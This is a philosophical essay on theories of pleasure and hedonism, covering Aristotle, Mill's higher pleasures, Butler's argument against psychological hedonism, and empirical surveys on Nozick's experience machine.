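Aristotle explained pleasure by what people do rather than what they think or want. In what is probably his earlier discussion, he says pleasure is the unimpeded exercise of a capacity in good condition, such as healthy sight or a trained mind. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that pleasure completes the activity. He doesn't explain this very clearly, but Wolfsdorf suggests this pleasure may be a favourable attitude with which someone engages in the activity when it is going as well as it can.

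It follows that there are as many kinds of pleasure as there are kinds of activity. Aristotle's evidence is that each pleasure strengthens its own activity and interferes with others. People who love the flute, he says, can't follow an argument if they hear someone playing, because they enjoy the music more than the discussion. If both activities caused the same feeling, one might expect the flute to make the discussion more enjoyable too. But someone who believes that all pleasures share one feeling can reply that the listeners turn to the flute because it gives them more of that feeling, just as people leave one job for another that pays more.

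Wolfsdorf's own example is more persuasive. A musician who enjoys playing the lyre can't simply transfer that enjoyment to painting, because it grew out of years of practice with the instrument. This is some reason to think that pleasures are less interchangeable than Bentham supposed, at least for the people who have them.

Aristotle can explain the disappointed beer drinker, who is drinking but not enjoying it. The finished tax return is harder to explain, because the activity is over and was dull while it lasted. An Aristotelian has to say that the pleasure belongs to another activity, thinking about being done. Another objection, which goes back to Mill, is that a healthy nose may work perfectly on a powerful stink, and the more sharply it picks out the smell, the worse the experience. Aristotle could answer that a stink is not a suitable object for the sense of smell, but if "suitable"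 just means "enjoyable", he has not explained enjoyment.

### Babies, rats and good moods

Infants and animals are a problem for Feldman's theory. A baby at the breast seems to be enjoying itself, but it seems too much to say that the baby is pleased about the fact that it is having a certain sensation. Heathwood thinks his theory does better, because people readily attribute desires to animals, as when they say that a rat ran into a trap because it wanted the cheese. But the rat's desire is for the cheese, and his definition requires a desire about the taste, so he has to add that being in favour of a sensation takes no more thought than feeling it. Ryle need only say that the baby is absorbed in feeding, and Aristotle that it is feeding well.

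Good moods are a problem for nearly everyone who thinks pleasure needs an object. Feldman describes Susan, a pessimistic student who takes a drug that makes her more cheerful without changing her beliefs or desires. He uses her against Davis, whose formula implies that she should be as unhappy as before. Davis answers that a cheerful Susan would see things more favorably and so would start wanting, for example, the weather to be just as it is. Feldman thinks she might be in a better mood without having any new, happier thoughts. But he also believes people can be pleased only about what they are thinking of, so he has to say that Susan's old thoughts now please her more or displease her less. If nothing in particular pleases her and she simply feels good, she is a counterexample to his theory too.

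There are several ways to find an object for such moods, besides saying that they are about life in general. In *The Nature of Pleasantness*, Massin (2008) suggests that euphoria has an object, but that a euphoric person attends to the feeling rather than its object. Massin treats a good mood as a disposition to react well to whatever comes along. Feldman and Heathwood could also say that Susan is pleased with the cheerful feeling itself, or wants it. This last reply seems best, since a disposition alone wouldn't explain why it feels good to lie in bed in a good mood with nothing to react to. But the object of her pleasure is then one of her own feelings, which a drug can produce.

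The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another possibility, that pleasure is an attitude of openness or welcome that usually has an object but can exist without one. Some evidence suggests that pleasure depends less on objects than belief does. Depression dulls pleasure in almost everything and antidepressants can restore it, but no illness removes a person's beliefs while leaving her hopes and fears intact. A person's usual mood probably accounts for most of the pleasure in her life, so moods would be a very large exception to the rule that pleasure has an object.

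### Objects that do not exist

The chemist with the contaminated sample can be overjoyed about a discovery she never made. On Feldman's theory, this follows in two steps:

1. To be pleased about a discovery is to have a certain attitude toward the proposition that one has made it.
2. People can have attitudes toward false propositions, as they do whenever they believe something untrue.

On several accounts, someone who wrongly believes she has discovered an element can be pleased *that* she has, though this may sound wrong because it seems to imply that she made the discovery. Penelhum required only that she think she knows she made it, and Feldman allows people to take pleasure in states of affairs that never happened. Heathwood's wider theory has the same result, since she wants to have made the discovery and believes that she has. Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, seems to have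 held that pleasure always involves a false judgement that something good is present.

These theories therefore tie the chemist's joy to a thought about a discovery, which need not be real, so a pill would have to supply that thought as well as the good mood. Sensory pleasure differs in one respect, because its object is a sensation, and nobody can enjoy a sensation that isn't occurring. Only the sensation has to be real, though, so anything that produced the same warmth as a bath would give the same pleasure.

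Aristotle's view makes pleasure depend more on the world, though how much more varies with the activity. Seeing requires something visible, so the pleasure of seeing a friend requires the friend. Someone who hallucinates the friend is not seeing, and any pleasure he gets must belong to some other activity, such as imagining. Only people who do research can have the pleasure of doing it. The mistaken chemist had that pleasure because she really did experiments, even though her element didn't exist, but someone who takes Stock's pill in an armchair doesn't have it. The joy of believing one has succeeded doesn't require success, because it belongs to thinking, and people can think about things that don't exist. It would still be a pleasure, though Aristotle would probably have ranked it below the pleasure of contemplating a truth, since he thought the best pleasures come from exercising a capacity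 on its best objects.

Plato took the stricter view that pleasure consists in the restoration of something a person lacks, as when a hungry man eats, together with the experience of that restoration. If something else produced the same experience, he called the result a pseudo-pleasure. On his view, a pill that made a starving man feel exactly as though he were eating his fill would give him no pleasure.

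## Whether the worth of a pleasure depends on its object

On Bentham's view, if reading a poem and playing push-pin feel equally good to someone for equally long, they are worth the same to that person. He wrote in *The Rationale of Reward* that, prejudice apart, push-pin has the same value as music and poetry, and is more valuable than either if it gives more pleasure. The slogan people attribute to him, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", is Mill's misquotation, according to an editor's note on the Classical Utilitarianism Web Site.

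Bentham was discussing how governments should treat the arts and sciences, so he also considered their consequences. He wrote that anyone can play push-pin but few people relish poetry, and that push-pin is harmless while poets stir up passions and prejudices. He defended the Russian minister Potemkin for playing solitaire, arguing that the *Iliad* might have given him a taste for bloodshed. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, distinguishes a thing's pleasantness from its value, which is its whole contribution to a happy life. A follower of Bentham can therefore rank poetry above push-pin if it leads to more pleasure later, but can't value the pleasure of poetry more just because it comes from poetry.

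### The mollusc and the oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to suppose that he had no mind, memory, knowledge or true opinion. Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, remember that he had, or be able to work out that he would again. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and the argument leaves Protarchus speechless.

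Socrates relies on a test of sufficiency. If pleasure were the good, a life full of it would lack nothing. But everyone would rather have pleasure together with thought than pleasure alone, so pleasure isn't the good. Thought isn't either, because nobody would choose a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses the reply that pleasure is conscious, so a creature that isn't aware of a sensation gets no pleasure from it. But the mollusc may lack only the thought that it is enjoying itself, and a baby presumably enjoys milk without that thought. A better reply for hedonists is that people get much of their pleasure from memories and hopes, so Protarchus would need enormous pleasures of other kinds to make up for losing these. Socrates stipulates that Protarchus would have the greatest pleasures, but people who recoil from the life of a mollusc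 are probably imagining a dull one.

In Crisp's modern version, in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, an angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. It can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful, popular and successful, and die at 77. Or it can be an oyster, whose life will be dull and whose only pleasure will be like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

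Suppose Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one. Haydn's total over 77 years is 7,700, which the oyster overtakes after 7,700 years. Most people would still choose Haydn's life. The two pleasures aren't equal, since the oyster's is weaker at almost every moment, but the case is just as much a problem for anyone who thinks that only the amount of pleasure matters.

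Bramble suggests that the oyster's extra years are worthless because they only repeat a feeling it has already had. Someone who watches the same silly sitcom repeatedly may laugh as hard each time and still seem to be wasting their time. By contrast, getting to know one person feels different from getting to know another, and each great novel gives a pleasure that no other book does. If only new kinds of pleasant feeling add value to a life, that would explain why friendship and art seem to matter more than beer, without assuming that the objects of these pleasures matter in themselves. But this is hard to believe of pain. Someone's hundredth migraine is surely bad for them even if it feels exactly like the other ninety-nine, and it would be odd if repetition removed the value of pleasures but not the badness of pains.

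### Mill's higher pleasures

Critics had called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs since the time of Epicurus. Earlier utilitarians usually answered that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and are safer than those of the body. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill agreed, but thought they could also have said that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable in themselves than others.

Mill's test is to ask people who have experienced both pleasures. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then it is the more desirable pleasure. If they prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, then it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly counts. Mill was confident that people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer a life that uses their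 higher faculties, since few would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. He concluded that "it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". The pig may be more content because its few capacities are easily satisfied, but Mill denied that contentment is the same as happiness.

Mill defends the judges by arguing that nobody has a better way to compare even the quantities of two pleasures. To find out which of two pains is more acute, one has to ask people who have felt both. This is a good reason to consult the judges. But Mill himself attributed their refusal to become contented fools mainly to a sense of dignity, and someone who refuses for that reason may not be comparing pleasures at all.

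The test is also difficult for higher pleasures to fail. Mill knew that many people who loved poetry at twenty prefer easier pleasures at fifty. He said that some of them give in to temptation and others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures. This must be true of some of them. But a person who still enjoyed both and calmly preferred the easier ones would be a counterexample, and Mill only doubted that such people exist.

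The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Sobel quotes in *Varieties of Hedonism*, would not give up the pleasure of reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or the pleasure of chocolate for any amount of fiction. So a refusal to trade may show that two pleasures differ in kind, but it does not show that one ranks above the other.

Even if the judges are right, Mill faces a dilemma about why they are right:

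1. The higher pleasure may be better because it is more pleasant. Mill has then added nothing to Bentham, who also preferred the more pleasant of two pleasures.
2. It may be better for some other reason, such as being nobler. Something besides pleasure then makes people's lives go better, and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

G. E. Moore accused Mill of this inconsistency in 1903. Vergara replies that Moore misunderstood the word "quality". When Mill wrote in an earlier book that a gallon of wine differs from a gallon of water in quality, he meant only that they differ in some respect other than quantity, not that wine is better. Hauskeller points out that the pleasures of eating when hungry and reading a good book could be equally intense and still feel different, and that a hedonist can accept this. These points show that Mill could believe in different kinds of pleasure, but they don't explain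 why one kind should be worth more than another, which is what the dilemma is about.

Crisp's reply is better. He accepts that higher pleasures are better because people enjoy them more, but denies that how much people enjoy something depends only on intensity and duration. Even someone who prefers lemonade to tepid water does so because the lemonade is cool and sweet. Likewise, Crisp's reader who prefers *Pride and Prejudice* to any amount of lemonade will mention its wit, syntax and characters. These qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much, but reading it is good for her only because she enjoys it. Crisp adds that if the beauty of the syntax could make her life better directly, it should also do so when she doesn't enjoy it, which he finds implausible.

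This resolves Mill's dilemma, but it leaves him agreeing with Bentham about equal pleasures. If someone enjoyed push-pin as much as *Pride and Prejudice*, playing it would be just as good for that person. Crisp sees this and imagines the angel offering to change the soul's desires so that it wants the oyster's pleasures very strongly. At the time, Crisp thought that the more people want an experience, the more they enjoy it, so he concluded that a hedonist has to "bite the bullet" and say that the oyster's life could then be better for that soul.

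### False and malicious pleasures

Other critics of hedonism keep the enjoyment the same but change its object. Later in the *Philebus*, Socrates describes a man who imagines getting a great deal of gold and enjoying it immensely. He compares the man's soul to a book in which a scribe writes opinions and a painter illustrates them. If the gold never comes, the opinion and the picture are false, and Socrates argues that the pleasure is false too. He grants that the man really feels pleasure, just as someone with a false opinion really has an opinion. Protarchus objects that only the opinion is false. He also rejects Socrates's suggestion that pleasures are bad only by being false, and says that people call them bad because of some other great evil that comes with them.

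Whether to call a pleasure false may be mostly a matter of words. Feldman, who thinks pleasure is an attitude toward a proposition, can say that the proposition is false. It matters more whether the falsehood makes the pleasure worth less to the person who feels it. Suppose two women spend thirty equally happy years among friends. One woman's friends love her, while the other's are only pretending to, and she never finds out. Many people think the deceived woman's life was worse for her, though it felt just as good.

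Malicious pleasures raise a different problem, because they need not involve any mistake. A man who enjoys seeing his rival fall downstairs may know exactly what happened and how much it hurts. His pleasure may feel as good as someone else's pleasure at a friend's recovery. If it is worth less to him, that must be because another person's suffering is a bad thing to enjoy.

### Adjusting the value of a pleasure

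Feldman showed how a theory that counts only pleasures and pains could accommodate these judgements. On a truth-adjusted version, a pleasure is worth more if its object is true. On a desert-adjusted version, it is worth more if its object deserves to be enjoyed. On both versions, one can think of a pleasure's value as its intensity times its duration times a weight, *w*, that depends on the object.

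Suppose, purely for illustration, that three people each have a pleasure of intensity 8 for an hour. Let *w* be 1 for a pleasure with a true or deserving object and ¼ for one with a false or undeserving object. The three pleasures then have these values:

| Pleasure | Unadjusted | Truth-adjusted | Desert-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemist is pleased about a discovery she has made | 8 | 8 | 8 |
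| A chemist is pleased about a discovery she has not made | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| A man is pleased that his rival is in pain | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Anyone worried about both the malicious man and the mistaken chemist needs both weights, because adjusting for desert helps only with the first case and adjusting for truth only with the second. Adjusting for truth doesn't help with the oyster either, because if the oyster is pleased about anything, it is pleased to be feeling warm, and it really is feeling warm.

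The size of the weight also matters. With a weight of ¼, malicious pleasures of 40 are worth 10, so a sufficiently cruel man still does better than the successful chemist. With a weight of zero, malicious pleasures never do anyone any good. With a negative weight, they make the man's life worse while he is enjoying himself, which hedonists can't say because they think only pain makes a life worse.

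Pains are a further problem for the truth-adjusted version. Suppose a hospital mistakenly tells a father that his son has died, and he spends a night in agony before someone corrects the error. If false pleasures count for a quarter of their face value, it seems that false pains should too, but the father's night was surely as terrible as it would have been if his son had died. One could adjust only pleasures, but it would be hard to explain why truth should affect the value of pleasures and not the badness of pains.

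According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Feldman does not adopt either adjustment for the value of lives, although he has more sympathy with adjusting for desert. He suspects that people who object to base pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto those who enjoy them. He does adjust for desert when he evaluates whole worlds, but there the adjustment depends on whether the person deserves the pleasure. The malicious man's pleasure could count for 8 in his own life but for much less in the value of the world, because he doesn't deserve it. This seems to capture much of what people find offensive about his enjoyment.

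The old dispute about Mill recurs over whether the adjusted theories are still hedonism. Feldman answers Moore that only pleasures and pains have basic value on each of these theories. Yet on the truth-adjusted theory, truth affects how well a life goes, even though truth without pleasure adds nothing. Similarly, suppose a university multiplies each applicant's exam score by a number that depends on their family's income. In one sense it counts only exam scores, since an applicant who scores zero still gets zero, but income also affects who gets in.

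Bramble proposes a stricter definition in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), on which hedonism implies that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off in their lives as a whole. The truth-adjusted theory fails this test, because the two women felt the same pleasures but only one had real friends. The desert-adjusted theory might pass, if pleasures with different objects count as different pleasures. But it would fail Crisp's test, which requires that only their pleasantness makes pleasures good for people. Bramble seems right that Feldman's desert-adjusted view is closer to the hybrid theories of wellbeing, on which people benefit when they are attracted to things that are objectively worth having. The adjusted theories may still be true, but anyone who accepts one agrees that a pleasure's worth depends on more than how good it feels.

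### The strict hedonist's reply

A strict hedonist gives every pleasure a weight of 1, whatever its object, and explains why people are tempted to change the weights. On this view, people who say that the deceived woman, the malicious man or the oyster has a worse life are noticing something real other than how good the life is for the one living it.

Part of the explanation is usefulness. False beliefs usually lead to trouble, and people who only pretend to be friends are unlikely to visit anyone in hospital. Crisp compares the value people place on truth and achievement to the moral rule against lying, which a utilitarian can defend as a good way to promote happiness while denying that honesty has value of its own. He also suggests that hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members with food and esteem, so people may have come to value achievement for reasons that have little to do with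 whether it benefits the achiever. People who have learned to value such things continue to value them in invented cases where they do no good.

It is also hard to think about the man who enjoys his rival's fall without condemning him, and easy to mistake that condemnation for a judgement that his pleasure does him no good. Sobel considers this reply when discussing a life of artificially produced pleasure, and is unconvinced. He points out that even people practised at separating moral value from what is good for a person still think that there are better lives. Sobel's point has less force in the malicious man's case, because there is something to condemn in him, whereas someone who passively receives pleasure need not have wronged anybody.

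Hedonists about wellbeing can agree that Haydn's life is admirable and the oyster's isn't, since they are free to think that great music has aesthetic value and that the world would be poorer without it. But Crisp doubts that admiration is a good guide to what benefits a person, because it depends so much on the standard of comparison. Writing *War and Peace* looks less impressive next to creating a universe, and nobody admires a mouse that excels by the standards of mice as much as they admire Mozart. He also uses the familiar example of someone who achieves a great deal but enjoys none of it. People could admire her without thinking she is well off.

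Her case supports the strict hedonist less than it seems to. An adjusted theory also implies that her life is worth nothing to her, because any weight multiplied by zero pleasure is zero. Her case shows at most that achievement is worthless to people who don't enjoy it. Achievement might still make the pleasures of people who do enjoy it worth more.

Hedonists also have a positive argument for ignoring whatever a person doesn't experience. Bramble argues that death is the permanent end of a person's experiences, so a person's life is the set of all their experiences. Something can be good or bad for a person only if it affects their life, so it has to affect their experiences. It is doubtful that the claim about life follows from the claim about death. One might say that a company dies when it permanently stops trading, but that doesn't make the company the set of all its trades. Bramble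 also observes that nothing seems able to harm or benefit people once they are dead, as one would expect if only experiences mattered. But many who think that a deceived life is worse also believe that a betrayal after someone's death can harm them.

The strict hedonist explains malicious pleasures better than false ones. Heathwood's explanation of why a sadist's pleasures offend people also applies to the cruel man, since people are angry partly because he benefited. It fits the deceived woman less well, because people pity her and she is no less kind or admirable than the woman with real friends. Feldman says that those who pity her are looking at her life as observers, when they should be imagining it from the inside. A hedonist already counts any pain the deception caused her, so if it caused none, there is nothing to count. But people who think she was unlucky already know that she never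 noticed the deception, and it is not obvious that the view from the inside is the right one, since it includes her false belief.

That leaves usefulness. People have good reason to fear false friends, and they may be unable to switch this fear off just because a philosopher tells them that the deceived woman will never find out. But pleasure presumably evolved because it aided survival, so a similar argument could cast doubt on its value. Crisp replies that all human beings have sought pleasure, whereas some cultures have cared little for individual achievement. That may be so, but valuing friendship is hardly confined to a few cultures. A strict hedonist can still say that the woman wanted real friends and didn't get them, but that this did her no harm because she never felt it.

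## Whether people want the pleasure or the thing itself

The woman with false friends presumably wanted friends, not just the pleasure of seeming to have them. Psychological hedonists have to say that she wanted friends only for the pleasure she expected from them, much as people want money for what it will buy. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the best-known argument against this view in a 1726 collection of sermons.

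### Butler's argument

People enjoy eating food and don't enjoy swallowing stones. Butler thought this must be because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. His argument has four steps:

1. People get pleasure from some things and not from others.
2. The difference is that they already want the things that please them.
3. If a desire has to exist before a pleasure can arise, it is a desire for the thing and not for the pleasure.
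4. Therefore people want things other than pleasure.

The chemist, for example, is overjoyed by her discovery because she has wanted to find a new element for years. If her brother, who finds chemistry dull, found the same element by accident while helping her tidy the laboratory, he might feel almost nothing.

The second step does not hold for all pleasures. A newborn likes sugar the first time it tastes any, and the smell of a bakery can please a passer-by who was thinking about something else. Heathwood would say that she wants the smell once she notices it, but then her desire begins only when she smells it, and she wants a sensation. Butler's claim is more plausible for the pleasures of winning, revenge or hearing that a friend has recovered, which people feel only if they already care how things turn out.

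In 1992 the philosopher Elliott Sober made a more serious objection to the third step. A desire that comes before a pleasure can still depend on a desire for pleasure. Someone might want pleasure, believe that eating will provide it, and therefore want to eat. The desire for food would come before the pleasure, as Butler said, but pleasure would be the only thing this person wanted for its own sake. Psychological hedonists accept that people want food, but deny that they want it for its own sake.

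Butler's defenders can reply that people seldom get much pleasure from obtaining something they want only as a means. Someone with a headache wants an aspirin but doesn't enjoy swallowing it. If the chemist wanted the element only as a means to joy, it is hard to see why finding it would give her any. A hedonist could answer that her upbringing has made her enjoy believing she has discovered something, just as nature has made babies enjoy sugar. But then she should be content to have the belief without the element, which is roughly what Greg Stock's pill would give her.

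### The discovery pill

Stock promised that the pill would be more fun than research, but Yudkowsky took this as a reason to avoid it. If he had wanted only pleasure, the promise would have made the pill more attractive to him.

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky suggests that people confuse a consequence of an action with the reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he will be in less pain, but his main reason may be to finish the post. To show that people want only pleasure, one would have to show that pleasure is their only reason for acting, not just the most important one. He credits this point to a paper by Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

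Yudkowsky thinks that whether he wants a discovery depends partly on whether anyone enjoys it. He imagines a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever see them, and says he places no value on it. His view is therefore compatible with pleasure being part of what people want in nearly every case.

A hedonist might say that Yudkowsky refuses the pill because he would hate to know that his joy was fake. Yudkowsky anticipates this and says he wouldn't enter a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that simulates whole environments, even if he could take a pill to forget that he had. Forgetting would spare him the unpleasant knowledge later, but the hedonist could reply that he is avoiding the unpleasantness of contemplating the offer now. The same explanation could cover the soldier in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* who throws himself on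 a grenade to save his comrades. Perhaps he can't bear the thought of letting them die.

But the theory now says that people do whatever they find most pleasant, or least painful, to think of doing, which is different from saying that they always aim at their own future pleasure. The soldier finds it bearable to think about his comrades' survival, and Yudkowsky likes to think about a real discovery. If thoughts of things other than one's own pleasure can move people by being pleasant, the theory allows people to want almost anything.

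### Nozick's machine

Yudkowsky is only one person, and he was arguing for a position. The same question had been widely discussed since Nozick (1974) put it to readers in *The Experience Machine*. His machine would stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Users would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. In a 1989 version, they could enter for life and would forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy would provide machines for everyone, so nobody would have to stay behind to look after others.

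Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who had spent years in the tank would not be brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality that other people didn't make. He then imagined machines that would supply what was missing. A transformation machine would make its users as brave and kind as they liked, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He found all these machines disturbing mainly because they would live people's lives for them.

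Philosophers have drawn two different conclusions from the experience machine. The first is about what people want:

1. If people wanted only pleasant experiences for themselves, they would plug in, because the machine offers more of them than real life does.
2. Most people who understood the offer would refuse it.
3. So most people want something else.

The second is about what is good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, states it as follows:

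1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism about wellbeing implies that it would be.
3. So hedonism about wellbeing is false.

Someone who agrees with Sidgwick can accept the argument about wanting and still say that people who refuse to plug in are mistaken about their own good. People don't always choose what is best for them. They put off going to the dentist, and they give up things that would benefit them for the sake of their children. Nozick saw that refusal alone doesn't show that the machine would fall short of the best life. He wrote that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. Bramble therefore reads his question about plugging in as meant to get readers to see that the machine would not be best for them. Feldman thinks that in 1974 Nozick was discussing only what people care about, but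 in the 1989 text Nozick asks directly whether plugging in would be the very best life.

One can also argue from what people want to what is good for them by inference to the best explanation. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out such an argument, in which most reasonable people refuse the machine even when told to ignore their responsibilities, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The argument then needs a further inference, that reality matters to them because it really is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people also value wealth, but nobody concludes from this that not valuing wealth is a mistake.

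Hedonists who want to answer the argument about wellbeing without recommending the machine have to reject the argument's second premise. One way is to adopt Feldman's truth-adjusted theory, on which most of the machine's pleasures are worth less. Another is to argue that nobody could survive plugging in, because erasing the memory of having done so would end one person's consciousness and start another's. Bramble replies that being plugged in while asleep would still seem bad, even though there would be no memory to erase.

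The experience machine is also a problem for desire theories, though philosophers often assume it isn't. Some people would like to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that the machine would be better for them. But many of those who refuse to plug in think that life in the machine would be a poor life for anybody.

### How many people refuse, and why

In August 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who got Nozick's experience machine scenario, 66 (84%) refused to plug in (Weijers, 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). When asked why, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine wouldn't work properly. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years,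 a reason any hedonist could give.

Philosophers were no better than other people at accepting the terms of the thought experiment. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or added to the story, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher, for example, objected that a girlfriend would be sad.

These answers make the 84% a poor measure of how many people prefer reality to pleasure. But if one discards a third of the refusals, about 44 remain, against 13 acceptances. Distrust of the machine therefore explains some of the result, but probably not most of it. This problem affects the argument about wellbeing less, because one can ask about someone who has already spent a lifetime in a machine that never failed.

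### Starting inside the machine

A different explanation is that people dislike change. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, and psychologists have found it in many kinds of decision. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 testing for it by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. If they care only about how much pleasure and how much reality each life contains, it shouldn't matter where they start.

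Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tested this on undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man in sunglasses comes to the door, explains that because of a mix-up the student's entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether the student wants to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. When the story included nothing about life outside the program, 54% wanted to leave. The figure was 13% when students were told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

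The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13% with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. But the students in that version were choosing between their present lives and prison, so a preference for pleasure would explain their answers as well as a preference for the status quo. The Monaco version is better evidence of a preference for the status quo, because half of the students stayed where they were when they could have had reality and a great deal of money.

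The groups were so small that the figures for Monaco and for the version without details differ by a single student, and each has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. De Brigard also didn't give Nozick's original story to any of his groups, so the comparison with 84% is between different students at different universities. Even at face value, the results don't support the view that status quo bias is the whole explanation. About half the students were willing to give up the only life they had known for a real one they knew nothing about. If people refused Nozick's machine only because they disliked change, nearly all of De Brigard's students should have stayed.

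Basil Smith, another philosopher, doubts that staying in the machine is irrational. As Weijers (2019) summarises his objection in *There's No Place Like Home*, people who leave lose their home and everyone they know, and it is reasonable to want to avoid that. In a further version of De Brigard's scenario, life outside was "not at all like" the life the students had experienced, and 59% chose to stay. Smith put a similar question to a more varied sample in two countries, with more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% chose to stay. These figures fit Smith's explanation and status quo bias equally well, because a bigger change also means a bigger loss.

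In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tried to find out how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, whether they should accept a machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life, including time with improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% said that they should. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached, 68% said that they should accept.

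Weijers concludes that people don't value reality much without their families. That seems right, but the result is awkward for psychological hedonism. Both groups could have had convincing copies of their friends. If they only wanted the experience of having friends, it shouldn't have mattered where the real ones were. Yet about a quarter of them seem to have refused the machine because the real people were still outside. Some may have felt guilty about abandoning their families, although Weijers had told them to ignore the effects on others. That guilt would also show that they cared about something other than their own pleasure, unless they refused only to avoid feeling guilty. But the machine would have spared them the guilt anyway by making them forget.

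In the first of these surveys, people who were more depressed or more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some associations may be due to chance.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers designed a scenario to reduce status quo bias without reversing it. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, leaving aside his family and everyone else. About 55% of the 77 students who answered chose the machine.

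The 40-point rise in acceptance from Nozick's original story came in three stages. Acceptance rose by 16 points when Weijers rewrote the story to remove distractions, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger, and by 12 more when the stranger's past was divided between the machine and real life. Only the last change directly removes the status quo. Choosing for someone else may reduce bias, but it may also make people care less about anything other than that person's comfort. Parents, for example, often want a pleasant life for their children but a harder one for themselves.

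In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Boris would also be much happier in the machine. Students who thought reality was good for him might still have thought this much extra pleasure was better. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

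The contrast between 55% and 10% choosing the machine suggests that people care about both pleasure and reality, and give up one when they can get enough of the other. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that such answers are calculations of what people would get from each option, not views about what is valuable. The answers do look like calculations, but Rowland's participants must have counted reality among the benefits, because their options differed in nothing else.

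Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The omission probably didn't matter much, since only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and hedonists forced to guess should have split about evenly. A harder problem is that Boris gave up no pleasure by living the real life, so even someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would choose it, in case reality matters too. The survey therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much pleasure for it.

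### Pills instead of machines

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants chose pleasure when it came from a machine and 53% when it came from a pill. Some of the increase may be because pills are more familiar and less frightening than electrodes.

But people also give up much less by taking the pill. It changes how they feel but not how they perceive the world, so they keep their real friends and their real work. Those who accept it have chosen to feel better than their circumstances warrant. Stock expected people to take the joy of discovery *instead of* making discoveries, and we can't tell from a majority in favour of the experience pill whether they would. A chemist could take the pill every morning and then go to the laboratory without any inconsistency.

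In 2021 K. Inglis imagined connecting every sentient being to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin, with no simulated world and so not even the appearance of an object. Only 5.3% of her participants at a Chinese university said this would be a good future that people should want to achieve. That is much lower than any figure for Nozick's machine, perhaps because people want at least to seem to be doing something. But Inglis asked about everyone's future, so her participants may have been making a moral judgement rather than saying what they wanted for themselves.

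In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that the preference for reality is largely an illusion, and adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people turn down the machine. Risk aversion is a plausible explanation when the choice is irreversible. It doesn't explain Rowland's result, because Boris faced no more risk in one life than in the other.

### Two lives with the same experiences

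The philosopher Eden Lin thinks we should compare two lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end, one in reality and the other in a machine, rather than ask people whether they would plug in. Crisp had used a similar comparison, in which both people seem to write a great novel, make scientific discoveries and fall in love. If the real life is better for the person living it, then something other than experience affects wellbeing. Nobody has to give up a familiar life or trust a machine, so status quo bias and fear of malfunction do not affect the answer.

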